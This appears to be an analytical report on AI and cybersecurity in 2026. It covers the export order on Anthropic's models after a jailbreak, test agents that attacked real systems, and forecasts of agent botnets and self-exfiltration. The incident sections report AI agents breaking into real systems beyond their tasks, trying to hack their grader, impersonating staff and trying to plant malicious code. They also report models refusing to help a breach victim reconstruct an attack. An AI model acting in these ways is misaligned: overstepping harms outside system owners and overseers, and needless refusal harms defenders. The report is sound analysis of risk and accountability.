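The *offence-defence balance* describes whether a change in technology helps attackers or defenders more for the same effort. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, who wrote in April that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." A program contains a limited number of flaws, and its maker can scan new code for them before release, when no attacker has seen it. A single patch can then protect every user who installs it, even if an attacker later finds the same flaw.

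The pessimistic case starts with the defender's need to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Zhuo and colleagues add that important infrastructure often relies on old or specialised components that hardly anyone maintains. AI makes these components worth attacking, and there may be nobody to write the patch. The same models may also be less help in defending them. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that language models do best on material like their training data, such as widely used open-source software.

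*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, offers a way to combine these arguments. It argues that when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws, the extra effort helps attackers at first and defenders later. While both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives attackers more flaws that nobody has fixed. Once both search very thoroughly, defenders have already found almost everything attackers find.

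A simplified version of the model makes this easier to see. A program has *N* flaws, and each side independently finds any one of them with probability *p*. Defenders fix a share *r* of the flaws they find. The number that attackers know about and can still use is, on average:

*N* × *p* × (1 − *r* × *p*)

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix 12% |
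|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

The middle column shows Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, a rise followed by a fall. The last column uses 12%, the share of Anthropic's open-source reports that had led to a patch by November, and shows no fall. In this model, better searching eventually favours defenders only if they fix more than half of what they find. Firefox, which has paid staff and updates itself, is close to the middle column. Many volunteer projects could be nearer the last one, although 12% is probably too low for the long run because more patches will arrive with time.

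Attackers may need more than one flaw, which lowers their chance of success. If a program has 100 flaws, both sides independently find 99% of them, and defenders fix all the ones they find, the chance that attackers have at least one left is about 63%. If attackers need a flaw in each of three separate layers, and each layer has its own 100 flaws, the chance falls to about 25%. Layers of defence like Mozilla's can therefore lower a company's risk even if it doesn't find every bug.

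Glasswing was meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers, unlike the equal contest in the table. If defenders find and fix 90% of the flaws while attackers can find only 10%, attackers can use about one flaw in 100. Once attackers get an equally good model, the head start helps only to the extent that defenders used it to make repairs. Anthropic forecast that defenders would have six to 12 months. Partners who own their code may have used that time well. For open-source software, 629 known patches by November is a small number compared with 37,966 candidate flaws, even if a large share of the candidates turn out to be harmless.

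### Proving that a flaw is absent

Defenders can also try to rule out a whole type of flaw instead of finding each instance. Mozilla had earlier changed Firefox's design to block one method of escaping from its sandbox, and it saw in the logs of its AI scans that the models tried this method many times and failed.

*Formal verification* goes further. A programmer writes down exactly what the software must or must not do, then constructs a mathematical proof that the code meets this description for every input it covers. A small program called a proof checker checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because if a model makes up a false proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Nobody has to trust the model, which is an advantage over a vulnerability report that a person has to investigate.

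Formal verification had been rare because it took so much labor. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

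Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that this kind of progress is a reason to stop relying on a race to patch. Galois sells verification, but its argument follows from the backlog figures, since a flaw that verification has ruled out needs no report, patch or update. The hard part is stating the right property to prove. One of the October proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and the input stays under a set size. That kind of proof would not have caught the flaw in the dental practice's booking system, which showed patients each other's files without any memory error.

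## The June 2026 US order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. It switched them off for everyone that night, and the department dropped the order 18 days later. The department did not publish its evidence, so most of what the public knows comes from leaked letters, unnamed officials and Anthropic.

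### Before the order

In April, US officials had wanted defenders to use Anthropic's new model. Hours after the company announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, convened financial executives to warn them about its abilities. Several large banks then began testing it at the officials' urging. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting with major lenders the next day. India's finance ministry and Japan's financial regulator met banks later that month, and Australia's regulator held several meetings of its own.

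The US government had no settled procedure for approving models. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary procedure in which developers could show officials a model up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that the order explicitly avoided licensing. Anthropic says the government approved the release of Fable 5, while officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained that the company had failed to "honor" the order.

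Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report of another dispute. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's discovery that week may therefore have been the trigger for the order rather than its main cause.

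### From release to reversal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version on general sale, had much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way past its safeguards, known as a *jailbreak*, that involved presenting security work as ordinary programming.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about other companies' leading models. At least five more companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

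Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, officials gave it 90 minutes at 1 p.m. The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline.

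After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return on 26 June to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under a further letter on 30 June, a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

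### The government's reasons

Two news agencies obtained Lutnick's first letter and described it differently. News Times (2026), carrying Bloomberg's report, wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), from Reuters, reported that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Both accounts could be right, since Lutnick could have named a danger without giving evidence that it was likely.

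Officials offered other reasons outside the letter.

| Reason | Who gave it | What would have met the concern |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Lutnick, in the letter of 12 June | Tighter control over who gets access |
| Another company had found a way past the safeguards | Officials, to Anthropic and to journalists | Better safeguards |
| The government's own systems were not ready | An unnamed official, on 12 June | A few weeks to strengthen them |
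| The government had evaluated the risk of spreading the models | Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, in July | Unclear without the evaluation |

The order fits none of these reasons very well. A ban on all foreigners, including allies, goes far beyond the worry about Chinese and Russian intelligence, and Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. Restricting users by nationality is also an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same trick. Most likely, officials wanted the models offline quickly and used the legal power they already had.

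That power was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that customers use these models remotely and never receive a copy. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department did not yet have it. No court settled the question, because a customer that sued over the order dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

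There is still a good case for acting. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its filters, and Amazon got past part of those filters within days. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Officials had one day to decide and could not know how far the jailbreak went, and a short interruption is easier to reverse than a successful attack on a bank. They say they asked for a voluntary pause first, and a source familiar with their thinking said a pause or a fix would have prevented the order. A source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. Despite its legal doubts, Mayer Brown thinks the fear of foreign military intelligence had "a factual basis in public record".

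### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same night, said officials had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Testers, including the US government and the UK's AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before release and had found no *universal jailbreak*, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no company could release a new model.

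Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, a detail its first statement left out. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

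This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak itself was. A task that eight models can do doesn't show how they differ on harder tasks. A more useful test would use the same jailbreak on targets that only a Mythos-class model can handle. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't report such a test.

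Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If the rate were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting past the filter at least once. But Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it monitors for misuse. The new filter blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one.

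Anthropic says that CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's paraphrase is fair, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had helped to bring about the order.

### The security leaders' open letter

On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos, Zoom's security chief and the founder of Google's OSS-Fuzz.

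The letter argued that the jailbreak only let people use Fable 5 to review code for flaws, which is everyday defensive work. Attackers could do the same with other models, including a Chinese open-weight one that no US order can withdraw. The restriction did little to hinder attackers, but it had "taken the best models away from defenders", who were in a hurry because Chinese models were only months behind. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research. Other security experts warned that AI companies, fearing punishment, might remove abilities that defenders already rely on.

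Few of the signatories can have known what Amazon had found. Katie Moussouris, founder of the consultancy Luta Security, had read the report because Anthropic showed it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it, and that colleagues had signed the letter without seeing it. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the jailbreak was. Moussouris, who also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, thought nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic's filter suggests she was too pessimistic about a fix but right that it would have a downside.

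Some critics found the letter inconsistent. It called Mythos-class models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but also lamented the loss of the best models. SC Media quoted Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security startup Embroidery, who said its statements "contradict each other" and noted that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the order, complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a threat and were now playing it down.

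The two claims are compatible if the models are about equal at simple code review and differ on harder work. In that case, however, the signatories could not use the simple cases to show that the whole model was safe. They also did not estimate what defenders lost in two weeks without Mythos 5 or nearly three weeks without Fable 5, and the government did not estimate what the order had prevented.

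### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June, with the order still in force, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries published a joint warning (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They predict that leading AI models will "exceed current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence, and they add, "The timeline is not years, it is months." Six officials signed the statement, two from the United States and one each from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

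The agencies did not say exactly what would happen within those months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* interpreted this as a warning that advanced hacking models would become widely available, while The Straits Times reported that they expected AI to outpace existing security practice. A forecast this vague is hard to prove wrong, but its short time frame has held up so far: by November, Google was describing a system that turned new patches into attacks without human help.

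The statement gives company boards and executives five practical steps:

- disconnect systems that do not need to be exposed to the internet;
- install security updates faster;
- deal with old systems that their makers no longer support;
- limit who can log in to critical systems, and check their identity more strictly;
- rehearse the response to a break-in, on the assumption that one will happen.

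The agencies admit that these steps "are not new", and CyberScoop notes that the advice has barely changed in decades. It is still sensible, because AI speeds up attacks that mostly rely on old weaknesses. A dental practice that updates its booking software promptly and keeps a tested backup is safer even if the agencies' forecast is wrong.

The agencies wrote that attackers already used AI and that "Defenders must do the same". This advice was awkward to follow that week. Two of the signatories worked for the US government, whose order barred citizens of the other four countries from two of the most capable models for cyber defence.

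### What each asked people to take on trust

CyberScoop noted that the Five Eyes statement cites no secret sources. Readers have to trust the agencies on the forecast, but they can judge the advice for themselves and ignore it if they disagree. Anthropic and its customers could not ignore the US order, which stopped people from using a product they relied on, under threat of criminal penalties. The order therefore needed better public evidence than the Five Eyes statement did.

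Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Such letters have usually concerned particular buyers of computer chips, mainly in China. Amazon's report, the government's evaluation and CAISI's tests of the safeguards remain unpublished.

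Some secrecy was reasonable, because a full description of the jailbreak could have helped others repeat it. But the department could have said who tested the models, what standard it applied and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for this information in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) and offered to hear sensitive material in a classified meeting. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models in the same way.

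Kessler gave a partial reply at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such work belonged to CAISI. He confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the order and said the rules did not require a review.

An independent evaluation matters here because one company raised the alarm and another rebutted it. *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs' claims, experts say* (Geller, 2026) describes a survey of 111 national security practitioners, who worried that the US government depends too much on the AI industry's expertise.

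Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A government could publish such scores without revealing how the jailbreak works. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's examples would score low on what they add to existing tools. Outsiders still cannot tell how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for.

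## AI agents that attacked real systems, and the warnings that followed

The US order of June 2026 was meant to control who could use a capable model. Over the following months, AI companies and testers disclosed that agents they were testing or developing had attacked outside systems without being told to. Rules about who can use a model would not have prevented these attacks. In August and September, company leaders issued two of the year's most quoted warnings about AI and hacking, one of which relied directly on these incidents.

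### The attack on Hugging Face

From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability before release and had turned off their safety filters. The attack had nothing to do with the task OpenAI had set. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, counted about 1,200 agents, which sent more than 70,000 messages and files to a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

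Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal" in the attack. He was using the attack to argue for slower AI development, so he had no reason to play down the damage.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack around 21 July, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a blog post drafted with Claude. The post, citing Hugging Face's incident report, adds that when the company's security team asked leading AI models to help reconstruct the attack, Claude Opus and Fable refused. Their filters apparently could not distinguish the victim of a break-in from someone planning one.

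OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate and gave them over a thousand unedited transcripts of what the agents had done. METR (2026) took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did in those weeks, but not enough to determine whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

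Some security specialists also doubted that METR was the right investigator. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, complained in *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!* (2026) that nobody with cyber security experience had contributed to the report. METR advertised for a forensic analyst after publishing it. Martin has a point, since working out how someone entered a network is forensic work, but METR is better qualified than most security firms to work out why an agent chose to attack.

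### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The company had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue*. The review missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated back to January 2026. The model that time was an early Claude Opus 4.6.

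Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic notified everyone affected. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

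*Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reported a month later, in October, that the company had disclosed further cases, in which Claude agents meddled with government sites during testing. This is compatible with the company's earlier statement that there was "no other case" if the newer cases were less serious, but the earlier statement then depends on how serious an incident must be for the company to count it.

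Being told that a target is simulated partly excuses an attack on it, because a human tester given the same false assurance might also have attacked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) nevertheless blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the model: *motivated reasoning* (reasoning towards the conclusion that suits the task) and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal.

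Simple accidents also contributed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test in which the firm's engineers invented a company name that matched a real web domain. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the models tried to get into the real domain, although nobody had told them to leave the test network.

Johnson (2026) writes in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that agents from Meta, as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, had hacked their way onto the open internet.

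### The British government's own test

The UK's AI Security Institute, whose tests of hacking ability are meant to inform the public about such risks, caused an incident during its own testing. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran 122 attempts by AI agents at two of its security puzzles. Willison (2026) quotes its technical paper, which reports 19 instances of agents taking "unsanctioned action on the live internet". Noqta (2026) attributes 17 of these to Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' actions included an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project using fake identities on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

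The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm. It told GitHub before publishing its account on 4 August, helped to remove what the agents had left behind, and notified the users the agents had contacted. AISI also accepted that its test design was partly responsible. It had deliberately given the agents internet access. This was its normal practice at the time, but it has since stopped doing so.

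Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. In Anthropic's July review, the figure was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Differences in character between Claude models can't explain a gap this large. Most of the 141,006 runs probably gave Claude no real opportunity to take such actions, while AISI's test gave it access to the open internet and a puzzle it kept trying to solve. Neither figure is a general rate of bad behaviour, and quoting either one alone can make the problem look negligible or routine.

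AISI later replayed the scenario. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack. When asked separately, the model often described such an attack as harmful. These findings are the best evidence against the idea that the agents simply mistook real targets for part of a game.

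### Probing by agents with ordinary tasks

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 September, presents evidence that AI agents tried to hack three providers of public data between May and June: the University of New Mexico, a statistics site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers, led from the non-profit Transluce, linked at least some of the activity to groups of agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. They traced the activity back to at least 6 March.

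A day later, *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Australia had disclosed an intrusion in which an OpenAI agent reached non-public government information. Transluce had described only an attempt on an Australian site. If the two accounts concern the same event, the outside researchers' records understated it.

These cases are more worrying than the Hugging Face attack in one respect, because the agents appear to have been looking up public facts. The Hugging Face attack came from a hacking test with the filters off. Martin quotes a Turing Award-winning AI scientist who joked that it was like ordering an autopilot to hit the ground after removing the system that prevents crashes. That is a fair comment on the test, but it doesn't explain why an agent sent to find health statistics would try to break in.

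More cases followed within days. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described failed attempts on a US Education Department site and on Library and Archives Canada, along with aggressive probing of the sites of the White House and several federal departments. Its data showed no sign that the agents had obtained anything that was not already public. The digital forensics company Asymmetric Security then reported that OpenAI agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 websites, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic.

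Later accounts exaggerated some of these findings. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) referred to reports that the agents had "hacked" the Education Department, though Transluce had called that attempt rudimentary and said it failed.

Another case, in October, involved Epoch AI, the research group that had measured how far ahead Mythos Preview was. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events during an outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed Epoch AI's site for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data. The effects were minor, but the incident is embarrassing because the industry had by then spent three months discussing how to keep test agents off other people's systems.

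### How soon people were told

The time between an incident and its disclosure varied from about a week to more than half a year.

| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | OpenAI, about 21 July | About 8 days |
| The UK institute's test | 25–28 July | AISI, 4 August | 7 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
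| RubyGems, a public store of software packages | 5 May–18 June | Outside investigators, 11 September | 12 weeks |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Transluce, 23 September | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Epoch AI | 2 months at most |

The RubyGems attribution was less certain than the others. In mid-September, 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article for general readers, reported that investigators blamed OpenAI agents but that RubyGems had not confirmed this.

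OpenAI and AISI published quickly when an incident was obvious. Disclosure took much longer when the developer had overlooked the evidence, as Anthropic did, or when outsiders had to reconstruct events from traces the agents left on other websites. The list of known incidents may therefore be incomplete. It would not include an agent's attack on a small organisation with poor records during a run that nobody reviews.

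### What this says about criminals

These incidents are in one way better evidence of capability than a score on a cyber range, because the targets were real systems that their owners had not built to be attacked. Claude gained unauthorised access in four incidents, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. But several attempts failed, including all of those in AISI's test, and nobody has counted the failures systematically.

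These incidents are much weaker evidence about crime, because two of the steps that matter for misuse were missing. The developers and testers running the agents had legitimate access, and none of them meant to attack anyone. In the hacking tests, they had also turned off the safeguards that a criminal would first have to get past. AISI pointed out that the models it had tested were not on sale in that configuration.

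Criminals could instead use open-weight models, which AISI put four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos 5, which came out in June, would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. The estimate is rough, but it means that the fact that a model is not on sale is only temporarily reassuring.

How often an agent strays also has little to do with misuse. If Claude attacks an outsider once in 23,500 runs, Anthropic has to search many transcripts to find the cases, whereas a criminal asks for an attack every time. The threat from misuse would depend on how often such an attack succeeds, how much it costs and whether the victim notices, and the incidents provide little information about these. One discouraging sign is that agents had been making strange requests through other people's websites since March, but the public didn't learn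 of it until September. Most of those requests were for public data, though, and would have been easy to mistake for ordinary automated traffic.

In most reported attacks, a person still directed the work. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker of attacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI, listed 289 cases up to 17 November. AI assisted a person in 197 of them, ran part of the attack semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack alone in 25. The tracker's compilers warn that it counts published reports, so the figures show what people noticed and wrote up.

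The incidents are still relevant to misuse, because a company has to rely on the same logs, filters and staff to catch both its own agents and those run by criminals. If it can't keep its own agents inside a test, customers have reason to ask how well it would notice a criminal's.

### The "limited window" letter

On 27 August, the day after METR published its report on Hugging Face, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations released an open letter calling for collective action. OpenAI led the effort. CBS News reported that the letter warned of sophisticated AI-enabled attacks on organisations ranging from hospitals to technology firms, and of a "limited window" in which to strengthen defences.

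Martin made fun of OpenAI for urging the world to defend itself against AI attacks in the same week that it published a further report on an attack by its own agents. The title of his post uses the term "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), which security specialists apply to alarming marketing that helps to sell products. His serious complaint was that the companies were presenting their accountability for what their products do as a cyber security problem for everyone else to solve.

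He also mocked Anthropic's promise to make properly sealed test environments the default, writing that malware researchers had worked that way since around 2009 to 2011.

This is a strong objection to the companies as messengers, but it doesn't show that the letter's prediction is wrong. Attackers were using AI more by August, and advice to strengthen a hospital's defences is sound even if it comes from a company with something to sell. However, the "limited window" is hard to test, because the signatories can say they were right if attacks increase and credit the defences if they don't. The Five Eyes statement in June was more specific because it gave a unit of time.

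### Amodei's warning

Amodei published his essay about two weeks later, in mid-September. It was about agents that attack by themselves and proposed slowing the development of AI, whereas the letter had been about people who use AI to attack and proposed better defence. The two positions are compatible but favour different policies. If criminals are the main danger, defenders want the best models soon, as the signatories of the June letter had argued. But if the models themselves are the main danger, a more capable model makes things worse until its makers can control it. Anthropic's leaders publicly backed both arguments.

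Amodei begins the passage that made headlines with Hugging Face. He describes the agents as having acted like a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed its own members for the success of the group and tried to hack the system grading its performance. He argues that a more capable group with "a similar level of *misalignment*", meaning behaviour that departs from what its makers want, could have done catastrophic damage. Because AI is improving faster and faster, he worries that agents like these might be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" six to 12 months later. He thinks the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

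The claim therefore holds only if the agents become much more capable, their makers fail to make them better behaved, and something goes wrong as it did in July. Amodei worries about what a swarm "could be capable of", without predicting that it will happen. He also says it would be a mistake to treat the Hugging Face incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

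A summary of the story in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026) kept the forecast's timeframe of six to 12 months and its reference to the "entire internet", but left out the assumption that the agents would stay as badly behaved as they were in July. The agents' behaviour is the part of the forecast that AI companies can do something about. Amodei's post sharing the essay had more than 70 million views within days, according to 凤凰网.

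### Would such a botnet work?

A *botnet* is a network of devices infected with malicious software that lets someone control them remotely. The devices' owners usually don't notice. The operator can order thousands of cameras and home routers to flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, or rent them out to other criminals.

Botnets long predate AI agents. In 2016 one called Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and over 600,000 at its peak. In March 2026 the US, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices. If roughly 20 billion devices are connected to the internet, that is about 0.015% of them.

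Martin replied that Amodei's forecast "is not a credible warning". According to Johnson, Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break into so many systems, how the botnet would survive, or how it would escape law enforcement. Greg Notch of the security company Expel made the same complaint and called the idea "far-fetched". Sabin also found few specifics in the forecast.

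They are right that the forecast doesn't explain the steps that would lead to a takeover. The internet consists of many separate networks running different software, so a flaw that lets attackers into one kind of device doesn't let them into most others. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Without a definition, nobody could tell whether the forecast had come true. The police action in March also suggests that a large botnet attracts attention.

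An unexplained forecast can still be partly right. The operators of the four botnets used ordinary tools to gain control of three million devices before the police acted. Google's exploit_agent has since turned new patches into attacks automatically. A botnet several times larger than any so far seems quite possible, but the evidence does not support extending the forecast to "the entire internet".

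Swarms may not need to take over everything to cause the damage Amodei has in mind. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of Doppel, which sells protection against attacks, told Sabin that swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. This is the best defence of the warning that anyone offered that week, although it supports a different claim from the one Amodei made.

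### The cost of a swarm

Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, called AI agents' dependence on computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet costs its operator very little because the victims pay for the electricity. AI agents need computing power for as long as they work. If it comes from a commercial provider, the provider can cut them off, and if the attacker uses an open-weight model instead, the attacker has to pay for the machines.

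A rough calculation shows how cost limits the number of agents an attacker can run. AISI's median run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. At that price, a swarm of 1,200 agents costs around $13,000 an hour, or $314,000 a day. A government and a few criminal groups could afford that. Running one agent for each of three million infected devices would cost about $33 million an hour, which nobody would pay for long.

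However, a botnet doesn't need an agent on every device. A few agents could find a flaw in a popular camera and write ordinary malware that spreads from one camera to the next at the owners' expense. The attacker's cost then depends on how many different kinds of system the agents have to break into. The cost constraint Lee describes would therefore limit an attack on the whole internet much more than an attack on ten million identical cameras.

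Attackers can also make someone else pay. The Register reported, in an article linked from Martin's post, that an intruder stole one of METR's access keys and used $600,000 worth of credits, and that nobody noticed for weeks. At the price above, $600,000 would keep 1,200 agents running for just under two days.

### Could a model copy itself?

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that humans could not "unplug" a leading model once it was released, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replied that such models need "ultraspecialist" machines that are in effect supercomputers and exist almost only in data centres. He said there was zero chance that Anthropic's most capable models could extract themselves and run elsewhere.

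Tait is right about the hardware, and Coxon's picture of a model hiding on thousands of ordinary computers is wrong for the largest models. But "zero" goes too far. Although a copied model would need somewhere unusual to run, data centres rent their machines to anyone with an account, and attackers already run AI from cloud accounts they have broken into.

The argument is also weaker against Amodei than its placement in the news coverage might suggest. In his scenario, the model does not have to run on the infected devices. It can stay in a data centre and send them orders, much as the human operator of a botnet does now, so the devices can include cameras that could never run a language model.

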